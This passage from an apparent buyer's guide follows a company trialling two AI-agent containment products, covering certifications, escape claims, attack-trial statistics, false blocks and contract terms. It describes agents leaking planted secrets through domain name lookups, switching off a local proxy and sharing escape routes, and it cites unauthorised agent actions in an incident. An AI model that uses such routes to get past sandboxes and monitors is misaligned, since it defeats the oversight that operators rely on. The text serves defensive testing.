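Calder asks both vendors for the same four documents:

- reports of outside tests, including who paid, which version and settings the testers used, which AI models took part, how much time they had, and what they left out
- a security target or, if the vendor has none, one page that states the exact product, the threats, the assumptions and the claimed protection
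- a history of flaws, with the dates on which somebody reported and the vendor fixed each one
- a list of known gaps, with advice on how to cover them

A layer may have no recorded flaws only because nobody has looked for them, and a long record of flaws can be a good sign if they were fixed quickly. Calder also asks how soon each vendor adopts security updates to the software it builds on.

Sluice's outside report covers the microVM but not the gateway, which enforces most of Calder's rules. Paddock has no outside report, but its vendor frankly lists the layer's gaps, including the domain name lookups.

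### What AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's work certify

Vendors may offer a certificate in place of some of this. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, includes the text of the standard. The standard requires controls that restrict agents to authorised services and alert someone when they try to go further, and it requires outside experts to test agents' tool calls at least every three months. But it lists sandboxed execution as optional, so an agent could hold the certificate without running in a sandbox.

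The certificate also applies to an agent, not to a gateway or hypervisor around it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders reply that they would lose money on that insurance if they certified weak products. That incentive is real, but weaker while the insurance business is small. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the auditor's part as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

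AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a certificate alone does not show that a particular use of AI has the right settings and controls, and that certificates should never replace the buyer's own judgement. The latest quarterly AIUC-1 test results are still useful, and Zeltser recommends that buyers ask for them.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to manage its AI work. Accredited bodies certify organisations against it. A certificate suggests that a vendor has a process for handling a reported flaw, but certification doesn't require anyone to try to get past the vendor's product.

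NIST doesn't certify containment for agents. It has several projects that a vendor might mention, and since a presidential order of September 2026 their titles say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence":

- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* plans to adapt the institute's catalogue of security controls to AI. The versions for single agents and for groups of agents are still proposals. The only outline that NIST has offered for comment concerns predictive AI.
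- Ten practices for handling incidents came out on 16 October 2026, jointly with two other US agencies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they are voluntary and address developers who train and evaluate AI models.
- Ten principles for giving agents their own identities and permissions followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, by NIST's own account, current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all of them.
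- Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, summarise what outsiders told the institute about agent security. Respondents widely agreed that familiar security practices still apply but need adapting.

A vendor that describes its product as "aligned with NIST" has compared the product with NIST guidance, some of which is unfinished. Calder can ask to see the comparison.

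### Reading a claim that no agent escaped

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven layers of control around the agents the company uses for tasks such as finding flaws and imitating attackers. It states that "none of our offensive agents have escaped their intended sandbox boundaries". This may well be true, but it is hard to tell how much it should reassure anyone outside the company.

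CrowdStrike refers to extensive testing with diverse models but doesn't give the number of runs, name the models or state a budget. That description could fit 20 runs or 10,000. Assuming independent runs with no escapes, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate would be about 14% after 20 runs and about 0.03% after 10,000.

The claim is stronger because its definition of escape includes data theft, publishing code and runaway spending as well as breaking out of the virtual machine. But the definition covers only unintended actions, and some of these agents are told to break out of things. Somebody has to decide afterwards which breakouts were part of the task, and a reader can't check those decisions.

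The configuration is also uncertain, because some layers may be inactive in any given experiment. Calder couldn't copy the standard policy anyway, because it blocks agents from pushing code to a remote repository, which Calder's agents do all day. Calder would have to relax that rule, and the clean record would then describe a different set-up from its own.

The container, the system-call filter and the process sandbox all appear to rely on the virtual machine's kernel, so one flaw in that kernel could defeat several of the layers CrowdStrike calls independent. The virtual machine and the network controls would remain. This is a good arrangement, but it has fewer than seven separate barriers. The network controls also permit traffic to the model provider, the kind of destination that received the documents in the Cowork leak. CrowdStrike's proxy adds credentials to requests so that the agent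 never holds them, but a buyer should ask whether it also rejects credentials that the agent supplies.

A checklist at the end marks the system as "independently testable" because it has an automated regression suite, a set of tests the company can rerun after each change. Such a suite is good practice, but it doesn't mean anyone outside the company has tested the system.

The same page has a frank section on limitations, which is more useful than the clean record. It lists, for example, the risk that the command filter, which recognises known patterns, could miss a new one. The claim would be stronger if it included the number of runs, the dates, the models, the active layers, and how often the same attacks succeeded with the layers switched off.

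### Running the trial

Calder now tests both products on copies of its own projects, in an isolated network like the one described for the gateway test. The agent's model, instructions and token budget are the same for both.

The testers write 40 attacks, each aimed at one forbidden outcome, and first run them with no layer in place. Ten never cause harm, because the model refuses or the attack doesn't work, so the testers drop them. In the trial, they run each of the other 30 attacks ten times against each product, for a total of 300 runs per product.

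Calder also runs ordinary tasks without the layer to see how often agents break the rules unprompted. Anjuna's *Three AI Giants, Three Hacks, One Missing Layer*, a security vendor's blog post, treats the UK AI Security Institute's incident as a base rate. About 8% of the runs in that incident included an unauthorised action, but the agents had hacking tasks and open internet access, so Calder's agents will probably break the rules less often. If they never break the rules without the layer, a clean record on ordinary tasks with it doesn't show whether the layer works.

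Before each batch, the testers run a **positive control**. They install the layer, set it to permit everything, and run one attack that is known to work. They must then find the dummy secret at the receiving server. This confirms that they can detect a leak with the layer installed, since a gateway might compress or rewrite traffic so that a search for the secret misses it. If the control fails, the batch doesn't count.

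**Dummy secrets.** Before each run, the buyer plants a different, newly generated random secret in each of four places: a project file, a file outside the project, the credential store and an environment variable (a setting that programs can read from memory). A leaked secret then shows which protection failed. Environment variables are included because, as NVIDIA warns, an agent with a command line can print them. One of the secrets should be a working key to an empty account that raises an alert when used. If an agent encodes the key so well that a search for leaked secrets misses it, the alert will still go off when the testers playing the attacker decode the key and log in.

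A buyer can test whether a policy is in force, since a correct policy file can still have no effect. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches a company's settings when a user signs in, keeps them in memory and refreshes them hourly. A running session could presumably keep a permission for up to an hour after it is withdrawn. Calder's testers therefore change a rule during a session and try the forbidden action every minute until it fails.

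The testers repeat the check everywhere an agent can run. On 1 July 2026, two Copilot programs enforced a company's central settings. The Copilot app and the cloud agent joined them later that month, when GitHub (2026) described any program outside the policy as a gap. Until then, even a correct settings file would not have applied to a company's cloud agents. The testers also try to switch off approval prompts. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) explains that companies can forbid this for some Copilot programs.

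*Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a checklist from the consultancy Convective, recommends keeping such attempts in a script and rerunning them after every change. It also recommends checking what a tool does when the operating system can't apply a rule, because some tools keep running without the sandbox. Calder tests this with a deliberately damaged policy file. Paddock refuses to start, which is the right response.

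**Forced failure.** The testers stop the gateway, cut its connection to the policy server, let its certificate expire and fill the disk that holds its logs. Throughout, a script attempts one forbidden connection per second, including during the restart, when the network may come up before the rules load. Sluice blocks everything when the gateway stops. When the log disk fills up, it lets traffic through unrecorded, and the vendor has to fix this before the trial can continue. At Calder's volume, a gateway that fails closed would interrupt about 60 runs during an hour's outage in an eight-hour day.

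**Time until a human responds.** The testers trigger a real violation one night without warning the staff on duty. They record when the layer raises the alert, when a person reads it and when the agent stops. They also check that the person can withdraw the agent's credentials, because a stolen key still works after the agent has stopped. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop expected some agent failures to unfold faster than people can react. If the drill takes 25 minutes, Calder should assume that an agent has that long to do whatever the layer permits, and it may want an automatic stop for the worst violations.

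Finally, Calder hires testers whom neither vendor chose. They use the most capable models they can get, and they first confirm that those models will carry out the attacks, since GPT-5.2 often refused in SandboxEscapeBench. They also give the agent administrator rights from the start, as if it had already found a kernel flaw. This takes much less work than looking for a new flaw, and it still tests whether each layer holds after the agent has taken over the machine. On a laptop with Paddock, the agent switches off the local proxy within an hour. Administrator rights on the laptop give it no comparable control over Sluice, whose gateway runs on another machine.

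The team has ten days and a fixed budget. If it finds no way through Sluice, Calder should record that result without converting it to a percentage.

### What 300 clean runs show

Sluice had no breaches in its 300 attack runs. Let $p$ be the probability that a run like these breaches the layer. If the runs are independent, the probability of no breach in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

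$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The true rate of breaches could be as high as about 1% of attacked runs. With $n$ clean runs, the upper bound is approximately $3/n$, so Calder would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower it to 0.1%.

Calder has 10,000 runs a month, but most won't include an attack. Nobody at Calder knows in advance what share will, but if it were one in 100, the same bound would allow about one breach a month.

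The bound also assumes that each run is a fresh test, and these weren't. The testers used 30 attacks ten times each. If a gateway blocks an attack because of a fixed rule, it will block the other nine repeats for the same reason, and they add almost nothing. A rough correction from survey statistics replaces $n$ with an effective number of runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of repeats per attack, and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

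| Similarity of repeats, $\rho$ | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound | Possible breaches in 10,000 attacked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 190 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 530 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 950 |

Calder can't estimate $\rho$ from a trial without any breaches, so it can't know which row applies. It would have learned more with the same budget by running 300 different attacks once each.

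The bound fails more badly against adaptive attackers, because their success rate doesn't stay constant. Suppose each run has a 1 in 5,000 chance of discovering a way out. A trial of 300 runs would then have about a 94% chance of showing no breaches. Over 10,000 runs, the chance that at least one agent finds the way out is about 86%. If agents can't share what they learn, Calder should expect two breaches. If every later agent learns the way out, as many did through the message board at OpenAI, and nobody closes it, Calder should expect about 5,700. Stopping agents from leaving messages for one another and responding quickly to the first breach could therefore prevent many others.

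Paddock had three breaches in 300 runs. The difference between zero and three is weak evidence by itself, because three breaches would all fall on the same product about one time in four if the products were equally strong. The cause of the breaches is much better evidence. In all three runs, the agent hid the secret in domain name lookups, the path that Calder had already marked as open. Closing that path would probably stop this attack, but Calder would have to rerun the whole set, because a repair can create another weakness.

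### Counting false blocks

To measure false blocks, Calder takes 20 ordinary tasks from the previous month and has agents repeat them behind each layer. This produces 2,000 legitimate actions per product. Two engineers compare every block with the written policy, without knowing which product blocked the action.

Sluice wrongly blocks 40 of the 2,000 actions, or 2%. At 50,000 actions a day, that rate would mean 1,000 false blocks, or five for each developer. Sampling error alone puts the true rate between about 1.5% and 2.7%, and the real uncertainty is larger because actions within a task resemble one another. Nearly all of Sluice's blocks would be mistakes because real violations are rare. If five of the day's actions were violations and Sluice stopped every one, 99.5% of its blocks would still be false.

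Of the 40 false blocks, 28 involve a single package host that was left off the approved list by mistake. Adding it would leave 12 false blocks, a rate of 0.6%, or 300 a day. Calder then has to repeat the attacks that involve permitted services, because the host is now one of them. It should also measure the new rate on fresh tasks, because reusing the tasks that prompted the fix would tend to overstate the improvement.

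Agents often retry a blocked action, so one missing entry can produce dozens of blocks. An agent may also find a permitted way to do the same thing. Calder therefore counts finished tasks as well as blocks. Agents complete all 20 tasks without a layer, 17 behind Sluice before the fix, 19 behind Sluice after it, and 19 behind Paddock.

### Contract terms and retesting

The trial covers one version for a few weeks, so the contract has to provide for testing after that. Calder wants the right to test the product at any time, bring in outside testers and publish the results, because licence terms that forbid testing have kept test results from reaching other buyers. A vendor can reasonably ask for time to fix a flaw before publication, but not for the right to block it.

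Calder also wants notice before the vendor changes anything that could affect containment, such as the hypervisor, the default settings or the format of the policy file. Changes to defaults are easy to overlook. Convective reports that from 22 October 2026, Copilot features that a company had left unconfigured would follow its global default policy. A feature could therefore behave differently even though nobody at the company had changed its settings.

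The definition of a reportable incident deserves more attention than the reporting deadline. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October practices from NIST and its partners define a control incident by an agent's *uninstructed* actions, and treat actions caused by a hidden instruction as instructed. That definition may suit a laboratory studying how its models behave, but in Calder's contract it would free the vendor from reporting the attack Calder fears most. Calder's definition should cover any forbidden outcome at any customer, whatever the cause, as well as near misses, in which only luck or a second control prevented harm.

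Incidents can also stay hidden for months. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recalls that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. If Sluice deleted its logs after 30 days, Calder could not reconstruct events like these. The contract should therefore require at least six months of logs, stored where agents can't change them.

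No certificate or contract says when a test result has expired. AIUC lists many changes that should prompt a fresh assessment, and for a containment layer the important ones are:

- a new AI model behind the agent
- a new tool, permission or approved destination
- a new version of the layer, its kernel or its hypervisor
- a newly published flaw or escape technique that might apply
- an incident or near miss, before the agents resume work
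- three months without any of the above

Calder doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. The scripted checks take only minutes, so it can run them each time. When it adopts a new model, it needs to repeat the 300 attack runs and have the independent team spend a few days testing.

### The decision

Calder wrote the pass rules below before the trial, so that neither the results nor the prices could influence them. The rules will suit many buyers, though the numbers in them should depend on what a breach would cost the buyer. Paddock fails mainly because Calder's threat model includes kernel flaws. A company with less to lose might accept that risk, close the lookup path and save the money.

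| Question | Pass rule | Sluice | Paddock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the threat model? | Holds even if the agent controls its own kernel | Pass | Fail: the proxy shares the agent's kernel |
| Does every permitted service have a limit? | No service without one | Pass | Fail: open domain name lookups |
| Has an outsider tested it? | Report covers the part that enforces the policy | Fail: gateway left out, so Calder paid for its own test | Fail: in-house tests only |
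| Does the trial register failures? | Every positive control reaches the server | Pass | Pass |
| Did any attack succeed? | None in 300 runs | Pass: upper bound between 1% and 9.5% | Fail: three, all through lookups |
| How much legitimate work does it block? | Under 1% of actions, at least 18 of 20 tasks finished | Pass after one fix: 0.6%, 19 tasks | Pass: 0.5%, 19 tasks |
| Is the policy in force? | Everywhere agents run, and a damaged file stops the agent | Pass | Fail: laptops only, not cloud sessions |
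| Does it fail closed? | No traffic during any forced failure | Pass after a repair | Pass |
| How soon does a person stop the agent? | Within 30 minutes, at night | Pass: 25 minutes | Pass: 28 minutes |
| Could an independent team get through? | Not in ten days with current models | Pass | Fail: within an hour |
| Does the contract allow testing, publication, notice and incident reports? | All four | Pass, with 60 days for repairs before publication | Pass |
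| Decision | Any failure needs a repair and a retest, or another control that covers it | Buy for one year and retest on the listed triggers | Reject for this threat model |
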